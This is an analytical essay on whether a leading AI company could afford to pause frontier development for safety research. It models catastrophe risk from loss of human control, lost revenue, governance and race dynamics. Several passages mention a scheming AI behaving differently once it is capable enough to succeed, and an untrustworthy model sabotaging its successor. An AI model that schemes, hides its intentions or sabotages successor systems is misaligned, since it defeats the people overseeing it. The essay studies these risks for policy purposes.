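Gan's model estimates how much safety a developer gains for the time it gives up. The inputs about risk are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, so the results are only as reliable as those judgements.

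The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. At any moment, its monthly hazard (roughly the chance that it happens within the month, while that chance is small) is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the developer's best system. The first term, h(F), is the danger of holding a system of that capability, which continues every month the system exists. The second term is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability the developer gains, and ends when the developer stops advancing. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves both dangers.

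At full speed, the probability of catastrophe over the 18-month takeoff period is 75%, with three-quarters of the danger falling in the last three months. The risk starts at about 0.5% a month and rises until a month at the final rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

Safety research at its ordinary rate removes 8.3% of all later danger each month, which halves the danger in about eight months. If the developer also moves the computing power from capability research to safety research, halving takes about 3.7 months. The next table applies Gan's equations to pauses at the start of the takeoff period, after which the developer proceeds at its original pace. It includes the pauses of one, four and ten months that leads of three, six and twelve months allowed in the earlier example.

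| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if safety research is half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 68% | 72% |
| 4 months | 49% | 62% |
| 10 months | 20% | 43% |
| 12 months | 15% | 37% |

On these assumptions, a one-month pause makes little difference. A four-month pause is well worth having but still leaves close to an even chance of disaster.

The 8.3% comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which thinks that outside assessment of each company's risk, with a limit set by the government, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that policy as a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same reduction. The model therefore can't show that a year of safety research removes much of the danger, because Gan built that assumption into it.

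Other people also start from a much lower estimate of the risk. Gan cites Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, which put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the risk starts at 25%, a four-month pause would reduce it to about 13%.

### Adding a rival and growing computing power

The table leaves out the danger from a rival that does not pause. In Gan's model of two countries, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race. If the leader alone pauses for twelve months and moves the computing power it used for capabilities into safety research, the chance falls to 29%. The leader's own systems account for 19 percentage points of that and the rival's for ten. If the leader uses that computing power to serve customers instead, the chance is 71%, so most of the benefit comes from the research rather than the delay.

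The fall from 80% to 29% also depends on the danger ending everywhere once the first country finishes the takeoff period, for example because its AI can protect the world from the other country's AI. If the rival's systems stay dangerous until the rival finishes too, the same pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 94%. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best twelve-month pause reduces the chance from 87% to 49%.

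Twelve months is the catch-up time assumed for the leading country, and a single company would probably have much less.

Gan's most effective plan relies on growth in computing power. The developer stops at the Automated Coder and puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, during which its computing power quadruples. It can then follow the development path it would have taken at full speed, one year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest goes to safety research until the takeoff period ends.

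This plan leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe if safety research is as productive as Gan's main estimate, and an 8% chance if it is only 0.69 times as productive. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and all of it over the first two, because they get nothing until month 30. In a version with a 7.5-month stop and some service afterwards, they lose only 4.1% of the five-year value, but the chance of catastrophe is 8% even if safety research is as productive as the main estimate.

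These figures leave out the rival's systems, so they are not directly comparable with the 29%. The plan also requires the leader to devote only an eighth of its computing power to capability research when it restarts, which would be too little to keep up with a domestic competitor with as many chips.

### When a pause adds danger

One objection to pausing is that it prolongs the danger from existing systems. In Gan's model, this danger is small at the start of the takeoff period, when holding the first system carries a hazard of only about 0.2% a month. Near the end, holding the strongest system for a month carries a chance of catastrophe above 40% if safety knowledge is at the level that full-speed development produces. A pause with extra safety research reduces the total risk only if it begins by month 16.7 of 18. If all the computing power goes to customers instead, the pause must begin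 by month 14.8.

If safety research achieves nothing, a slower developer spends longer with each dangerous system. Gan considers a developer that cuts the share of its computing power it uses for capability research from 50% to 7.7%. If the safety research is useless, this cut raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A badly timed slowdown can be even worse when the leader has a rival. In the model of two countries, a limit on monthly risk that applies only to the leader raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, and this gives the rival time to catch up with dangerous systems of its own.

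The other objection is that a pause makes later progress faster. The supply of chips keeps growing while capability stands still, so a developer that restarts with its usual share of them moves faster than it would have before. By Gan's equations, a twelve-month pause at the start shortens the takeoff period that follows from 18 months to about 11, and its dangerous second half from three months to two. After a four-month pause, the whole period takes about 15.5 months.

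Gan finds that this acceleration can reduce risk. Even if nobody learns anything during a twelve-month pause at the start, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer later spends less time holding each of the more dangerous systems. But in the model, a given advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year, which is hard to accept because faster progress leaves less time to notice faults. If the same advance is more dangerous when made faster, the acceleration could cancel some or all of the pause's benefit.

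A company can prevent the jump and keep the original pace by restarting with a smaller share of its computing power, as in Gan's plan. The shorter the pause, the less computing power it has to hold back. Competition is the main obstacle, because a company whose rival caught up during the pause will want to use every chip it has.

### A year or two, or many years?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to advance alignment, study what happens inside models, test them more thoroughly and run their own operations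 more carefully.

Amodei thinks extra time for safety work would be more useful now than a few years ago. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have been premature, because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people. Amodei compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks developers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong.

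That argument works only if lessons from today's models also hold for much stronger ones. In Gan's model, a twelve-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if all the knowledge carries over to the end of the takeoff period, and by 44 points if only half does. A scheming system might also behave differently once it was capable enough to succeed, which would make knowledge of weaker systems less useful at the time the developer needed it most.

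In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) stresses that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He thinks the right choices could make it very small. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he does not accept that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

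Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not expect a year or two to be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the research. If he is right, a few months would be far too short.

Part of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept. By Gan's equations, a year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, which is still not very small. Getting it down to 5% takes a pause of about 19 months, or a little over three years if safety research is half as productive. The delay needed to meet a strict monthly limit on risk also depends heavily on research productivity. Keeping each company's risk below about 1.6% a month delays development by 12 months at Gan's main estimate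 of productivity, 25 months at half that estimate and 52 months at a quarter of it.

Nobody knows which of these levels of productivity is most realistic, and the real level could be lower than all of them. Experiments like Anthropic's measure how much a method improves a model's scores, but not how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe. Amodei's year or two is much longer than a single company's lead, and he relies on coordination among companies and governments to provide that time.

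## What a pause would cost in revenue, funding and staff

A leading AI company could probably survive a pause of a few months, but its losses would rise quickly as the pause got longer. They would also depend on whether the company stopped training stronger models, using its newest model for its own work, or releasing new models to customers.

### Training, internal use and release

A developer can keep selling its existing products while it pauses training. Anthropic kept its current models available when it moved the start of its next model's training from November 2026 to January 2027, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

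The company can also use the freed computing power to serve customers. In Gan's scenario, this would roughly double what the company could sell. But those chips would not be available for safety research, so the pause would lose most of its benefit.

A pause would reduce sales later, when the next model is late. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic earned more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old. A company with finished upgrades could keep releasing them through a short pause, but after six months without a release, it would have no models that new to sell.

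Stopping internal use of AI slows research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, notes that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If so, going back to the AI help it had a year earlier would cut the company's research speed to about 60% of its present level, and doing so for three months would set it back by about five weeks. The estimate is rough, since METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. A company that gave up only its newest model would lose less time.

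A pause in releases affects revenue most directly. It may do little for safety inside the company, which can keep training and using stronger models. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic kept releasing other models during that time, and its revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale.

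A company spending its lead on safety near human-level AI would probably combine these measures by stopping training, reserving its best model for safety research, and restricting sales of that model to keep it from competitors.

### Three months without growth

Reuters, citing one unnamed source, put Anthropic's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) above $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Press reports said it was on course to reach $100 billion by December, which implies growth of about $7 billion a month.

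If growth stopped for three months, the annual revenue run rate would end up $21 billion lower than it would have been. Because the shortfall builds up gradually, it would average half that, or $10.5 billion a year, so the company would lose about $2.6 billion in revenue over the three months. If growth then resumed at its old pace, the company would stay $21 billion a year behind.

| Length without growth | Revenue lost in that time | Revenue lost in the next 12 months |
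|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.3 billion | $7 billion |
| 3 months | $2.6 billion | $21 billion |
| 6 months | $10.5 billion | $42 billion |

Anthropic's own accounts support the assumed pace. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Annualized revenue therefore rose by about $22 billion in one quarter.

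A company that paused training would still have products to sell and probably some upgrades to release, so the assumption that growth stops on the first day is pessimistic. But revenue could fall during a long pause. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. A company with an ageing model might have to cut its prices further to keep its customers.

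Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of what happens when a company's models fall behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the company's weaker growth that quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. Growth fell from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but the quarterly increase in dollars fell by only about a fifth, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Most customers stayed through one disappointing quarter, though a six-month pause would be a much harder test.

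### Contracts and cash

Anthropic could pay its bills through a pause of a few months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. In November it sold $26 billion of shares privately and expected to raise about $79.4 billion from its stock market listing, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The total of about $237 billion would cover operating costs at the third-quarter level for more than three years, even with no revenue.

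Those costs are growing fast, however, and Anthropic has promised to spend far more money than it has. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts, but Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it owes $252 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage".

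Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Over a three-month pause, they would total $9.3 billion, more than three times the revenue lost in the illustration. Anthropic would owe this money even without a pause, so it is not an extra cost, but it is a reason to keep selling.

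Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company therefore warns that slower growth could strain its cash and raise its risk of defaulting on its financing agreements, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. A three-month pause is very unlikely to have these effects, but a pause of a year or two might, unless Anthropic could renegotiate its contracts or sell the unused computing power.

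OpenAI may have less room. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had missed its own revenue and user targets. It also cites a report by The Information that the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether it could pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. Both are press accounts of private information from spring 2026, and OpenAI's position may have improved since.

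Google also has the advantage that its parent company earns money from advertising and cloud computing, while Anthropic gets substantially all its revenue from AI. The company in the lead may therefore not be the one best able to afford a pause.

### What investors might do

A pause could cost shareholders much more through a fall in the value of their shares than through lost revenue. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* cites a Reuters report that some investors cut their pre-listing valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it disclosed financial details. That $500 billion cut is nearly 200 times the $2.6 billion of revenue lost in the three-month illustration. Slower growth was probably one cause of the cut, but investors were also selling AI shares generally.

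A lower valuation mainly hurts a company when it has to raise money. To raise $80 billion, it would have to sell 4% of itself at a valuation of $2 trillion, but about 5.3% at $1.5 trillion. A pause therefore costs a company less if it has just sold shares than if it is about to. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay eleven days after the company's shares began trading. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, so a pause shortly before then would cost it more.

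### Customers and staff

Several business leaders told Axios that their IT teams avoid long-term commitments to any one AI model so that they can switch. Yeni Safak reports that open models' share of text traffic on the developer platform Vercel rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August. Yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to have moved a lot of low-value work to open models while still paying Anthropic for more valuable work.

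Customers who switch easily to a competitor can also switch back. Within a year, Google took market share from OpenAI, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue from businesses, and OpenAI's coding product then rapidly closed the gap with Anthropic's. A company that paused for three months and still had the best model when it resumed could probably win back many of the customers it lost. With only the second-best model, it would have much less to offer them.

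Staff are harder to replace. A researcher who joined the company to build stronger systems may not want to spend months testing existing ones, and could easily join a rival that is still building. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The second group is about 2% of its roughly 5,300 staff. A full pause in capability work would require far more people to change roles, and most of them would have other offers.

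Employees who own shares also have a financial interest in the decision. Most existing holders of Anthropic shares must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, with some early exceptions, so many employees will care a lot about the share price in the spring of 2027. A pause that lowered the price could turn staff against the policy even if they agreed with the reasons for it.

But a company can also lose people by not pausing. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them because they thought it was pushing the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices once candidates told them this was why they had chosen Anthropic. Amodei has an interest in giving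 this account, but he is well placed to know why people join.

The company would need its safety researchers most during the pause, but it would need the people who build stronger models when it resumed development, and a competitor might have hired some of them by then.

### Who could order a pause, or reverse one

Anthropic's chief executive can order a pause, and outside shareholders cannot vote it down. According to the company's listing prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many shares they own. Most of the strategic business partners' shares carry no votes.

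The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. It exists to help balance profit against the company's public mission. The directors it elects could in principle replace a chief executive who refused to pause, or one who paused against their judgment. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. The Trust would probably need the support of much of the staff to force a pause on unwilling founders.

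On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not "bend to either business or political pressure". The voting structure would let him keep that promise, but it is less clear whether he would want to if Anthropic stood to lose a lot. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down substantially only if the rest of the industry did too, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI.

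Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the OpenAI business and can remove them. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, but a pause in training would probably need a decision by the chief executive or the full board.

Investors and suppliers can influence a company even without votes. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models, but they also sell their own models. Anthropic warns that cloud providers could favour their own products in pricing, placement or access to computing power. Other investors in its private share sale, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, design or make chips. They would presumably accept a six-week delay, but a year without new training runs would threaten their sales, and a paused company would have to renegotiate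 with some of these firms.

### November 2023

Formal control can give a board little power in practice when staff and investors oppose its decision, as happened at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do so, and neither employees nor investors had a vote.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, then offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also stood to lose money, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman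 had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The board did not dismiss Altman to pause development, and it explained its decision very poorly. A board that published evidence of a dangerous model might get much more support. Still, the episode suggests that a board cannot easily impose a decision if most of the company's staff can leave together and another company will give them jobs and computers. By 2026 several companies could make that offer.

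A chief executive who wanted to pause would be in a stronger position, since staff sided with the chief executive in the 2023 revolt. Some staff might welcome the decision. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter on slowing down, according to Axios. But their signatures do not show that they would accept a pause by their own employer alone.

### Could a pause pay for itself?

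Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced the company's delay, WPXI reports. The rise added about $190 billion to its market value, which is hard to attribute to six weeks of extra safety work.

Other explanations are at least as good. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to one of them. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) also mentions new recommendations from banks and bargain hunting after the shares fell below their issue price, though it says Amodei's essay reassured some investors. The shares had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). The delay was also already public, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its October prospectus as a risk to the business.

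The price was also extremely volatile, rising from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to a close of $121.04 on 3 December (*Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100*, 2026). Movements of that size would hide any plausible effect of a six-week delay. At most, one can conclude that investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, and they might react very differently to a delay of six months.

A better commercial argument is that a pause might prevent an incident that would cost the company more. Suppose the company is worth $1.5 trillion and a catastrophe caused by its AI would wipe out that value. The illustration's three-month pause, which cost $23.6 billion over 15 months, would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by about 1.6 percentage points. The required reduction would be smaller than this, because the calculation counts all the lost revenue as lost profit.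 But if the pause also made investors cut the company's value from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, it would have to reduce the chance by about 25 points.

Much of the harm from such a catastrophe would fall on people who do not own shares. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company cannot lose more than everything it has, so if it counts only its own losses, it will underestimate how much caution is needed.

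The evidence that customers reward caution is mixed. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. Its revenue nevertheless more than doubled in the next quarter. The case suggests that a company with a strong product can afford an expensive decision made on principle, although refusing certain uses is not the same as pausing.

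A pause might also influence regulation. A company that paused voluntarily could hope to avoid regulation, but Amodei has asked for stricter law, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to build the next one. Tech Trenches objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford such costs much more easily than a smaller one still trying to reach the frontier. If that is right, the commercial reward for pausing would come from rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

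## Why a leader may keep racing, and what a rule for all developers changes

A company with a large enough lead to pause may still decide not to, because its competitors would keep building dangerous systems and might overtake it. A rule that binds every American developer removes much of that reason. It also gives the leader more time, because the leader then only has to stay ahead of China, and its lead over China is several months longer than its lead over the nearest American company.

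### A simple race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams that can each go faster by taking fewer precautions. Bova, Müller and Harack restate and extend the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could develop the technology with no precautions. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

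The result also depends on enmity, or how much a team dislikes losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's level of safety is

safety = margin ÷ enmity (at most 1)

where the margin is the difference in capability between the top two teams.

Suppose the leader chooses safety s and has margin m. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − m. Its chance of avoiding disaster would then be slightly less than s − m, and that is what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it, where e is enmity. The second team is content to lose as long as s is no more than m/e, so the leader can raise safety to that level without provoking it.

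If enmity is 0.5 and the margin is only 0.1, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same enmity and a margin of 0.4, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Once the margin is 0.5 or more, the leader can choose full safety.

The leader in this model uses its lead for safety, and takes more precautions when its lead is longer. The model doesn't measure this margin in months, but it can be loosely converted. If full safety would delay a team by a year, a two-month lead is a margin of about 0.17 and a six-month lead is a margin of 0.5. With the same enmity, the chance of disaster is about two in three with a two-month lead and zero with a six-month lead. Real races are much less tidy, but the example shows why a company that is level with its nearest competitor may take few precautions even if it is worried about the danger.

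More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are usually closer in capability. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range evenly from 0 to 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Teams would also be more careful if losing were less bad for them. Bova and his co-authors study a windfall clause, under which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner must donate half the prize, and teams consider the donated money 20% as bad as a disaster. In the example with a margin of 0.1, safety then rises from 0.2 to 0.36. But this works only if every company signs and believes that a winner with enormous power would still pay.

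*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) briefly summarises two newer models. Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors (2026) find that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, though they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

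In the older model, by contrast, the chance of disaster can rise when teams know more about their positions. This may be because those teams choose only once, so a team that learns the race is close cuts its precautions. If two firms want to hold back together over time, each needs to see that the other is doing so. Outside measurement of companies' unreleased models might therefore help most if it came with a common rule.

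### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more.

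The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize but could also suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with how often players had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group.

Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players in the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development about equally often, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns.

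The clearest result was that players responded to their opponents. Among players who were tied with their opponent and had just made a safe choice, the odds of making an unsafe choice next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one (p = 0.002).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, the odds that a player would choose unsafely next were about 34% higher for each step they were behind, but this was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Without players' first choices, the estimate was 27% and not significant (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen unsafely while their opponent chose safely, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafely again.

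The title therefore overstates what the data support. Every player faced a competitor, so the experiment also can't show how people would have behaved without one. If companies respond to each other as these players did, rivals that saw the leader slow down might show some restraint too. But AI companies, unlike the players, often can't see their competitor's last move.

### One lab's restraint and a rule for three

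Gan considers three equal labs that start the takeoff period together. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, devotes 5% to safety and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab has a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership that makes up half the industry's total value. A lab one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are tied.

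When the three labs race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximises the labs' joint value cuts the research share to 0.06%, which lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. The rule accounts only for what the labs themselves stand to lose, so shareholders who owned all three would want it even if they cared about nobody else.

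The research share can be so small because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of a lab's computing power is more than everything it had at the start.

The labs race because each one needs a much larger safety gain to justify waiting than it would under a common rule. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total danger by about 0.25 percentage points (strictly, points of cumulative hazard), which makes up for receiving profits later. A racing lab needs a reduction of about 8.3 points. About half a point of the difference is there because each lab counts only its own third of the danger it creates for the industry. The other 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the prize.

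The next table shows what happens if one lab holds back and the other two respond in their own interest.

| Research share of the lab that holds back | Research share of the other two | Chance of catastrophe, one lab holds back | Chance of catastrophe, rule for all three | Share of the rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

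One lab's restraint achieves less than a third of what the common rule does, mainly because the other two labs create most of the danger. If they didn't respond to that lab's restraint, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61%. They do slow down somewhat, which brings it to 57%. They slow down because, with one competitor almost out of the race, each can expect more of the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe.

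Holding back lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 1% in the first case and about 19% in the last, according to Gan's equations.

### What drives these results

Gan chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that racing labs would spend 50% on research. He did not measure this value, so the model cannot show that real labs would race this hard. If the prize rewards speed half as strongly, the labs spend 8% on research, the takeoff period lasts about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. At the original value, two labs spend 11% on research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Four labs at that value spend 95%, which is everything they don't spend on safety, and the chance is 81%.

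The benefit of a common rule also depends on how dangerous racing is to begin with. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the rule lowers that chance to 3.8%. The rule is still worth having, but it removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

The more serious limitation for a company deciding whether to spend its lead is that the labs start even and each chooses one research share for the whole period, so none can pause for two months and resume before a rival catches up. The table therefore shows the effect of one lab holding back permanently, and it probably overstates what a company with a real lead would give up by holding back. It does suggest that even if the leader paused successfully, most of the danger from its competitors would remain.

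Gan finds that the labs would also slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule if each immediately published all its capability findings, since nobody could then get ahead. But foreign rivals, which the three-lab model leaves out, could read the findings too.

### What a common rule does to the lead

Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and six months ahead of the nearest Chinese developer. If it stops alone, the American competitor catches up in about two months. If a rule stops every American company, that competitor stays two months behind while the rule lasts, and the pause can last about six months before the Chinese developer catches up.

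The AI Futures Project estimates that if every leading American company stopped, as a common rule would require, China would need about a year to catch up. In the earlier example of a follower that needs a year to catch up, the leader could pause for about eight months and resume with a lead still worth one month of its former progress. If the estimate is right, a common rule could lengthen the pause from less than two months to about eight.

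The rule would have to cover every company close enough to catch up if the leader slowed down. If it left out a developer three months behind, the leader would have only those three months to spend on safety before that developer caught up.

The rule would also have to cover what happens after the pause, when the two American companies are still only two months apart and both have more chips than before. If the rule expires then, the leader has to complete its handoff in the same close race that made stopping hard.

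The foreign rival also rules out the 69-month takeoff period. In Gan's model of two countries, a leader that spent only 0.06% on research would lose its lead after about 14 months. If the common rule can delay the three labs by at most a year, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, rather than to 6%. The 47% excludes the danger from the rival's own systems.

### Could the companies agree among themselves?

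Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may discourage companies from working together, even if their fears have little legal basis. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

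The antitrust risk depends on the kind of cooperation. Felstead's list includes joint safety testing, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause if a company crosses a safety threshold. Joint testing could improve what every company sells, but a pause delays better products, and Felstead identifies restrictions on output as one of the main antitrust concerns. An agreement between two or three leading companies might look especially suspicious if it also kept smaller competitors from catching up.

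Such an agreement might be legal. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which certain research ventures and work on standards get a "rule of reason" assessment, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. He thinks his model supports treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law firm he cites says that even the meetings on safety standards planned under the White House accord of September 2026 may raise antitrust concerns.

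A legal requirement would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

### Four ways to slow every American company

After the employees' letter of July 2026, the AI Futures Project took about a week to draft four options for such a requirement, which it calls tentative. The table lists them beside the closest cases in Gan's model, in which a foreign rival keeps racing.

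| Option | What every American company must do | Chance of catastrophe anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | 80% |
| 1. Temporary pause | Use all computing power to serve customers | 71% with a 12-month pause |
| 2. Minimum shares | Use, for example, 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | 41% |
| 3. Older models for research | Use only models that finished training perhaps nine months ago | 87% |
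| 4. Risk limit | Keep its risk, as outside assessors estimate it, below a set level | 97% |

The first option is the simplest and could start almost immediately. Auditors would only need to check that the computers were serving customers. But companies could still find more efficient ways to run their models and might prepare training data for use after the pause. This option also leaves no computing power for safety research, which provides most of the benefit of a pause in Gan's model.

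Under the second option, at most 5% of computing power remains for building stronger systems. The project would start with a lower minimum for safety research, perhaps 5%, and raise it once the rule seemed to work. Companies would have to publish most of that research, so a company that passed off capability work as safety research would be giving the results to competitors.

The third option slows companies most when AI is speeding up research fastest. A company might have to release a model to the public months before using it to build the next one. Outsiders would then have time to study an untrustworthy system before it had a chance to sabotage its successor.

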